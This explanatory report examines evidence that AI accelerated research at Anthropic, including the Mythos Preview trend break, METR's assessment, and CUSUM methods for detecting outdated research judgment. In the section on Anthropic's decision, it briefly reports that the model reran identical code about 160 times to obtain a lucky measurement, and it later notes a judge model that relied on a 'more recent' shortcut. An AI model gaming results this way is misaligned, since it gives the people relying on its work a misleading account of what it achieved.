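Anthropic runs the test on a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic uses each Claude model's highest-scoring settings and keeps only models that beat all earlier ones. It then fits a line on each side of a break date and divides the later slope by the earlier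 one. It does this for three break dates, which correspond to the three models before the newest one. Ho and colleagues had used a similar ratio in the simulations that produced so many false alarms.

### One new model, three ratios

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the series ended with this model, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the break date.

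The arithmetic is easiest to follow if progress is counted in months at the old pace. Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. For a ratio of 4.3, the index must have risen in those two months as much as it used to rise in 2 × 4.3 = 8.6 months. Mythos Preview was therefore about 6.6 months ahead of the old trend. An earlier break date spreads the same lead over a longer period. Suppose that the other two break dates were the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and that all the earlier models lay on the old line:

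| Break at | Months until Mythos Preview | Progress in that time, in months at the old pace | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 1.8 |

The last ratio is close to the 1.86 at the bottom of Anthropic's range, so a single model with a lead of six or seven months could account for the whole range. Whether that model passed a test for doubling would also depend on the break date the analyst chose, because the ratio drops below 2 for any break more than 6.6 months before the release.

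With the latest break date, the new line depends on two models, so any error in the newer one's score directly changes the slope. Later AECI data suggest that the pace before the break was about 15 points a year. At that pace, a two-point error equals 1.6 months of progress, which would change the highest ratio by 0.8 and the lowest by 0.2. The score for Mythos Preview was especially uncertain because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model.

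Anthropic repeated the analysis as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It also tried removing groups of models and benchmarks and described the ratio as relatively stable, but acknowledged in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, and it did not know whether later models would keep up the new pace.

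### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had achieved these without significant help from the less capable AI models of the time. Anthropic could not publish the details because they would reveal its research. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could trace to a particular advance, and they depend on researchers judging correctly how much their tools had helped.

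Anthropic also pointed out that the index measures only past effects. If AI had sped up the work on Mythos Preview, the credit would belong to earlier models, and nobody had yet seen how Mythos Preview would affect its successors. This is true, but it shows only that Mythos Preview was not responsible for any speedup, not that AI had not sped up research. It also means that a slope ratio can only measure the effect of the previous generation of research tools. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked separately whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

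The third argument is based on technical staff's estimates of how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4-fold. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so Anthropic estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold.

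Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, and sometimes the model had only reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admitted that it had looked into only positive claims.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's experience with the model rather than on any of this. They had used it widely in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them. On one task, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment, and Anthropic wrote that it held the conclusion with "less confidence than for any prior model".

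### Outside doubts about the evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, posed very little risk through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. The staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. METR objected, too, that the argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could automate all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the published evidence alone, but that later tests of Opus 4.6 had changed its mind.

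The evidence on Mythos Preview has some of the same weaknesses. Only 18 people answered the survey on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but did not hold any this time.

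The fourfold productivity estimate also has problems. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks what question the surveyed staff answered and how long they spent on it. It recommends that Anthropic either state its own view of the speedup precisely or leave such surveys out.

A more objective measure also suggested a large effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the lead researcher on METR's first time-horizon paper, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and other METR staff disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he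 is right, Anthropic's reasoning implies that doubling researchers' output would not double progress.

### Did the bend persist?

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. Its score did not count as evidence against the bend, because Anthropic's test ignores any model that does not beat the record. At the old pace, new models would have scored below Mythos Preview for six or seven months, so the test would have had no new data to show a return to the old trend until about October.

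Fable 5, a Claude model for general use in the same class as Mythos Preview, came out in June. By August Anthropic was stating in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and said "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

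By then Anthropic had also reworded the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, summarizes the version in force since July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if this is plausibly attributable to AI. The baseline is now fixed, so even a gradual speedup should register. Anthropic also no longer has to establish that AI caused the speedup, only that it plausibly did.

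In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk. METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, described their ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That statement could be true even if research had sped up, as long as the speedup was brief, had another cause or was smaller than 2×. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5× or more in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7× in the card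 for a Haiku model, the smallest Claude line. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

If the pace changed in October 2025, as METR later estimated, Anthropic published the first sign of it six months later, about as soon as it could have. The AECI's slope rose by about 14 points a year. For a change that size, with the same scatter as the public index (3.3 points) and five record-setting models a year, the kink formula gives a minimum delay of six to eight months. METR did not publish an estimate of how much of the speedup AI had caused until November 2026, 13 months after the break.

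### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3.

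Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would hardly be a speedup, so the choice of analysis adds more doubt at the low end than random error does.

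The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told METR about "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

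Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so the full report might not have settled the question either.

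METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

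Its conclusion is also narrower than some reports suggested. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers and called the link to wider abilities uncertain.

Cotra concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The first condition is a doubling of the pace, and the evidence is too imprecise to confirm or refute that it was met. The best estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but the interval extends well above and below 2. When a strict cutoff falls inside an interval that wide, the verdict depends on small choices of method.

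### From finding a break to explaining it

A slope ratio uses only release dates and scores, so the same bend could come from very different causes. They can still be told apart to some extent by what should happen after the break:

| Possible cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| One unusually large model | A jump, then a return to the old pace as compute returns to its trend |
| A lucky training run | One high score, then ordinary ones |
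| A new training method | A faster pace that then stays roughly constant |
| AI speeding up research | A faster pace that can keep rising as models improve |

Mythos Preview was the first of a new class above the Opus models, and some commentators attributed the jump to its size. The only estimates of its training compute, around 10^27 FLOP, are speculative. If the largest known run had grown 4.2 to 5 times a year from Grok 4's 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10^27 by April 2026. So Mythos Preview was probably not above the industry trend, though it could have been above Anthropic's own. METR, which had Anthropic's compute records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

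According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks this is wrong because Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, continue the faster climb.

The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart in several ways and reached a conclusion between the two. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not. Two of the unreleased models share a date with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same models. If so, they are not independent points and add little evidence about the slope.

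After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. He argued that the 2024 speedup in the public ECI was really a speedup at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's trend did not bend until late 2025, when it bent by about as much, and it was also roughly straight before and after. Since each company sped up once, by about a factor of 2, nostalgebraist saw no reason to conclude that Anthropic's speedup had a different cause from OpenAI's, which was large-scale training of reasoning models. It had just come later at Anthropic.

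This explanation fits the public scores and METR's view that causes other than AI contributed at first. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up that kind of training much later. OpenAI also has strong coding models, so if AI now speeds up research dramatically, OpenAI's scores should have bent a second time. If they did not, that would support this explanation.

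A change in the mix of companies can also produce a break that no single company experienced. Todd found this in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was on course for 8 times in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times a year. If one company's revenue grows 3.5 times a year and another's grows 10 times, the total grows 4.2 times a year when the second company has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8 times when it has half, although neither company's growth rate has changed. METR avoided this problem by testing Anthropic's models separately.

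**AI speeding up research.** METR's guess of 80% rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, but researchers' own reports offer an indirect check. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working much faster, and they should report that.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress, which comes from growth in training compute and better algorithms. If compute accounts for a third to a half of progress and keeps growing at the same pace, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for experiments matter equally, so labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their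 speedup at about 12.

This agrees with METR's conclusion, but it relies on the kind of self-report that METR criticized in May. It also conflicts with Anthropic's April calculation that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, far more than 12. The two calculations don't measure quite the same thing, since Cotra means researchers who think and work ten times faster, while Anthropic asked its staff about overall productivity. Most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much extra labor speeds up research when compute for experiments is limited. Anthropic did not publish its estimate of this effect.

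## What do these delays show about noticing outdated research judgment?

Anyone could have worked out from published papers that training compute had begun growing faster, yet the first explicit claim came seven to ten years after the change. Research success is harder to track because it has no unit or published series, and researchers often disagree about whether a project succeeded. The field could therefore take as long to notice a less visible change in which research works, and meanwhile people and models would keep choosing projects by outdated rules.

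The field's delays in recognizing trend breaks suggest that outdated research judgment might also go unnoticed for years. No published source appears to draw this inference, which is original to this report. It rests on an analogy, so it is not evidence that anyone's judgment is out of date now.

### Where the analogy is weak

The people who were late to notice the compute speedup were mostly watching the field as a whole, but research judgment is exercised by the people doing the research. Speech laboratories changed their methods around 2010 without any chart of compute. Researchers whose networks keep improving with size can decide that larger ones are worth trying without knowing how fast compute is doubling.

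This objection is strong for researchers who run many experiments in the area that changed. It is much weaker for people who judge from a distance, such as funders, reviewers and students choosing a topic. It is also weaker for a language model, which learns nothing from experiments run after its training unless someone gives it the results. Accounts of the period also concentrate on researchers who switched early. Those who kept refining older methods for another five years were learning from experience too, but their experiments no longer tested the best options.

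The break in the compute trend went unrecognized for years, in large part because nobody plotted the figures. A laboratory that scored its own research predictions would avoid that kind of inattention. Few seem to do so, at least in public, so research judgment is now about as poorly tracked as compute was before 2018.

Someone who predicts the results of experiments can also collect more observations. Notable models appeared about 3.5 times a year, each typically a factor of 30 away from the trend, while a person can make hundreds of predictions, each either right or wrong. The share of correct predictions can also fall in a jump, which shows up sooner than a kink. A standard monitoring method can roughly estimate how much sooner.

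### How quickly a scored record reveals a fall

Engineers use the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart to detect when a process goes wrong, and it can also be used to monitor research judgment. Suppose a person or model predicts whether each project will succeed and has been right 60% of the time. An analyst wants to know as soon as possible if that rate drops to 50%.

1. Start a score at zero.
2. After each outcome, add the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is at a 50% hit rate than at 60%. A miss has a chance of 50% instead of 40%, so it adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. A hit has a chance of 50% instead of 60%, so it adds ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182.
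3. If the score would fall below zero, set it to zero. Otherwise a long good run would build up credit that hid later failures.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

For example, two misses followed by three hits take the score to 0.22, 0.45, 0.26, 0.08 and zero. While the judge is right 60% of the time, the score drifts down by an average of 0.020 per outcome and stays near its floor of zero. At 50%, it climbs by an average of 0.0204 per outcome, which is half of 0.223 (the rise after a miss) minus half of 0.182 (the fall after a hit). This average climb is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two possibilities can be told apart from data.

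According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a threshold of h keeps false alarms at least e^h observations apart on average. A threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, is therefore enough to limit them to one per 1,000 outcomes on average. At 0.0204 per outcome, the score needs 6.9/0.0204, or about 340 outcomes, to reach that threshold. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the same ratio as the delay that CUSUM approaches when false alarms are very rare, and according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), no rule can have a shorter delay in that limit.

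A judge with 20 outcomes a month would take 17 months to produce 340 outcomes, and one with 200 a month would take less than two months. If each outcome also takes a year to arrive, the alarm for the slower judge comes about 29 months after the fall.

These figures are cautious because the 6.9 threshold is much higher than needed to limit false alarms to one per 1,000 outcomes. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that finding the exact relation between threshold and performance requires numerical work. A standard approximation suggests that a threshold of 6.9 would produce a false alarm only about once in 60,000 outcomes. A threshold of about 3 would produce one per 1,000 and detect the fall after about 110 outcomes, or five and a half months at 20 a month.

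The size of the fall matters more than the threshold. Each row below uses steps calculated for that row's fall, from a starting hit rate of 60%:

| Hit rate falls to | Outcomes needed, threshold 6.9 | Months at 20 a month | Outcomes needed, threshold tuned to one false alarm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,340 | 67 | 240 |
| 50% | 340 | 17 | 110 |
| 40% | 85 | 4 | 43 |

A fall half as large takes a cautious observer four times as long to detect. All these delays assume that the score was at zero when the fall began, the starting point that gives the longest delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes the work of Gary Lorden, a statistician who proposed judging alarms by their worst-case delay.

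A judge with a busy, scored record should notice outdated judgment in seventeen months, much sooner than the seven years the field took with compute. But an individual researcher who finishes four projects a year would need 85 years to collect 340 outcomes, and 27 years even with the tuned threshold.

### Do trained judges get worse on later work?

Drift in research judgment is easier to test in a language model than in a person, because researchers can score the model on work that came after its training. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to predict research success, and the drop in performance on later work has ranged from none to large.

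Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model descriptions of two AI research ideas, without results, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both possible orders, so random answers would score about 25%. With a tool that searched older papers, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before the training and 77% after it.

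On 45 pairs from language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five researchers per pair scored 48.9% (22 pairs). Human judgment was therefore a weak baseline to begin with, although the sample is small.

GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, gained much less from the same training, rising from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspected that its older knowledge of AI research was part of the reason. But GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model, so the comparison can't show how much the older knowledge mattered.

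In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reported a much larger drop. They built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards in language processing and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which scored 77.1% on test ideas from the same years as its training ideas. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular prediction, with results from 2024 onward, the trained models scored 41% to 49%, apart from one intermediate version at 29%.

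That second test covered new fields and a later period, and it was harder because it included pairs with nearly equal results. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, fell from 61.1% on the first test to 46.0% on the second, about half as far as the directly trained Qwen3 model. Roughly half of the Qwen3 model's fall may therefore reflect the harder test, and the rest could come from the new fields, the later dates or both. The best of Mule and colleagues' models scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen's group had collected.

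One model learned to give very short reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Preferring newer ideas is a good rule only while new methods keep beating old ones.

The cleanest test of time comes from Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained models to predict which of two papers from the same area and period would get more citations, using 720,341 pairs of papers from up to 2024. They then tested them on 904 pairs from 2025, with citations counted in July 2026. All the judges in this table had the same citation training but started from different models:

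| Starting model | Released | Accuracy on papers up to 2024 | Accuracy on papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% |

The four judges built on older models lost seven or eight points, and the two built on newer models lost none. This is consistent with drift if a judge needs recent knowledge of the field as well as training in judgment. Two weaker judges, built on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and Meta's Llama 3.1, were exceptions and did slightly better on the 2025 papers. The 2025 test also allowed smaller citation gaps in mathematics and some other fields, which would make it harder. Without the citation training, the four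 Qwen2.5 models behind the judges that lost seven or eight points still lost two to four.

The newer models might have done well because their training data included information about the 2025 papers. Tong and colleagues checked this with 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 models came out. The judges scored 80.4% and 81.4% on these pairs, compared with 80.9% and 83.4% on papers from January to July, so their judgment of early citations barely declined in the months after release.

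Few studies control for exposure this well. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) warns that a model given only older papers may still have seen the later ones in training. *SciImpact* (2026) similarly notes that models may already know award-winning and highly cited work, in which case the test measures whether the model recognizes the work.

Evidence from tasks other than judging research is also mixed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), language models trained on text from one year predicted text from nearby years best, and their performance fell more on later text than on earlier text. *FOReCAst* (2025), a test of forecasts about future events, found no systematic decline in performance with time since a model's training.

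None of these studies was designed to test judges across a known change in what works. The dated tests cover only a year or so after the training data ends, so a judge's good score in 2025 is weak evidence of how it would do after a break like the one of 2010 to 2012.

Accurate past results can mislead when the starting point has changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 real experiments. In one small case, they tested whether a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, would help in a setup called Nanochat. A simple statistical method looked up similar changes in other setups, where most had helped, and predicted a gain of 0.018 on the researchers' scale. The actual result was a drop of 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon. A language model that knew about the setup but had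 no records predicted a drop of 0.035.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

The CUSUM calculation assumes a steady supply of outcomes that everyone accepts, but research produces them slowly. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, and testing each idea had taken researchers an average of 103.4 hours. Citations take longer to accumulate, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract few at first and become influential years later.

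Reviewers also disagree about what counts as success. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. They trained models on the prestige of the journal that published each paper. That gives every paper a clear label, but the label records what editors valued. If the editors' judgment went out of date, a model that agreed with them would still score highly.

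Outcomes are hardest to get for projects that nobody ran. Suppose a judge reads 100 ideas and approves 20, of which 12 succeed, a hit rate of 60%. If only 20% of the other 80 would have succeeded, the judge is useful. Now suppose cheaper compute makes many of the rejected ideas practical, so that 60% of them would succeed. The judge is now no better than a random draw, but 12 of its 20 approved projects still succeed, so a CUSUM chart of approved projects would never raise an alarm.

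A break in the compute trend could easily leave research judgment outdated without researchers noticing, since it makes large experiments practical without making existing methods worse. Published comparisons don't solve this problem, because they cover only ideas that someone chose to test and publish.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published from January to August 2026. The proposals matched human ideas only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. Models often reached the same topics and methods but rarely the same concrete plans.

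A mismatch could mean that a model had found something people overlooked, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that the models' unusual ideas were mostly weak. But the experts belong to the communities whose choices set the standard, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. If a whole community overlooked a promising direction, both the comparison with human papers and the ratings could miss it.

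The same difficulty affects *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), in which eight models chose between next steps for a piece of research. Models often preferred a direction that the original paper's authors had not recommended, and kept that preference when the options changed order. Only pursuing both directions would show which choice was right.

An average can also hide failure in one area. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had frontier models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine learning tasks. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38 overall, but 0.81 on a task with tabular data and 0.02 on identifying plants from their leaves. In the study by Gong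 and colleagues, accuracy on articles from after June 2025 ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, with a chance level of 25%.

A judge's own confidence is not a dependable warning either. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from studies published after March 2025. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the question. The fine-tuned models of Gong and colleagues did better, in that they were more confident when they were right. Confidence can evidently be useful, but an analyst would first have to check it against outcomes.

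All models in the test by Bansal and colleagues also underestimated large effects. When a change was twice the typical spread of results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted about 1.2 times that spread. A judge that makes this error would undervalue the ideas that matter most just after a break, when some approaches start to produce far larger gains than before.

### What would shorten the delay, and at what cost

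The easiest step is to write down predictions before the results come in. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way on more than 30,000 questions. It freezes the evidence at a chosen date, cuts the model off from the internet, records its forecast and scores it when citations, awards or benchmark results appear. The researchers Wen and colleagues recruited took 9.1 minutes per prediction, so 20 a month would take a person about three hours. It also requires deciding in advance what counts as success and recording predictions about rejected ideas as well as approved ones.

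The larger problem with a model is keeping it in use long enough to detect outdated judgment. At 20 outcomes a month, a cautious alarm needs 17 months of results from the same model, and developers usually release a new one sooner than that. The record must then start over with the new model. Testing the new model on the old questions would save time, but its training data may already contain the answers.

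A judge can also learn from logged results. Wang and colleagues gave a language model records of earlier experiments from the same setup and asked it to rank new ones. The average rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.51 to 0.77 across five setups. In one setup, the weakest of 13 models ranked experiments better with records than the strongest did without them. But records from other setups led to worse choices of experiments in one of five cases, so old results need to be labeled with the conditions they came from. The records also took a lot of compute to produce, an average of 65 hours on a high-end GPU per experiment.

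Quick substitutes for final outcomes shorten the wait for each result but are less accurate. *rTaste* (2026) describes small experiments that test a recent paper's claims for a few dollars each. If a quick test agrees with the eventual outcome 80% of the time, whether or not the judge was right, a fall in the true hit rate from 60% to 50% appears as a fall from 56% to 50%. The alarm then needs about 950 outcomes instead of 340, which still takes less than five months at 200 quick results a month.

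The assumption that quick tests agree with completed projects a steady 80% of the time could fail when a trend breaks. In 2010, small experiments would have favored methods that worked well with little compute, and would have missed the advantage of large networks. A laboratory that relies on quick tests would therefore have to run some projects to completion to check that the results still agree.

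Predicting results takes even less compute, but predictions can't replace real results for noticing outdated judgment. In *MLE-World* (2026), a small model trained on past runs correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new machine learning programs without running them, compared with 41.1% for much larger models given only instructions. Such a model can help choose experiments, but because it learned from old runs, it may be out of date in the same way as the judgment it is supposed to check.

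Scoring each area separately can reveal local failures that an average hides. Suppose a judge gets 20 outcomes a month, split equally across five areas, and its hit rate falls from 60% to 30% in one area but stays at 60% in the others. The overall rate falls only to 54%. Detecting that drop on a chart of the overall rate takes about 930 outcomes, or nearly four years. A chart of the affected area alone needs about 47 outcomes, which takes about a year at four a month.

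Watching several charts at once makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to rise. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) uses ln((number of charts + 1) × γ), where γ is the desired average number of observations between false alarms. With five charts, this raises the threshold from 6.9 to 8.7, an increase already included in the one-year figure. Separate charts have a larger disadvantage when judgment declines a little in every area. If it falls from 60% to 50% in all areas, each chart needs about 430 outcomes to detect the change, or roughly nine years at four a month, while the single chart needs 17 months. An analyst with enough resources would run both kinds and raise the thresholds slightly more.

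A laboratory can detect the failure in the 100-idea example only by running some of the projects that the judge rejected, and it has to choose them at random. If a researcher picks the rejected ideas that look most promising, the results reveal little about the rest. Suppose the laboratory starts 20 projects a month and uses two of them to test randomly chosen rejected ideas. If the success rate of rejected ideas rises from 20% to 60%, a CUSUM chart with the 6.9 threshold needs about 18 outcomes, or nine months, to detect the change. If it rises only to 40%, the chart needs about 66 outcomes, or nearly three years.

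Trying randomly picked ideas loses some of the gain from following the judge's advice. With a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea a judge ranks highest achieves, on average, the square root of R² times the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Claude Opus 5.5, with an R² of 0.49, that is 70%, while a random pick gains nothing on average. Giving a tenth of the places to random picks would therefore lose about a tenth of the gain from the judge's advice. Picking only from rejected ideas would lose slightly more, because they are worse than average when the judge is good. The loss shrinks as the judgment goes out of date, and reaches zero when R² does.
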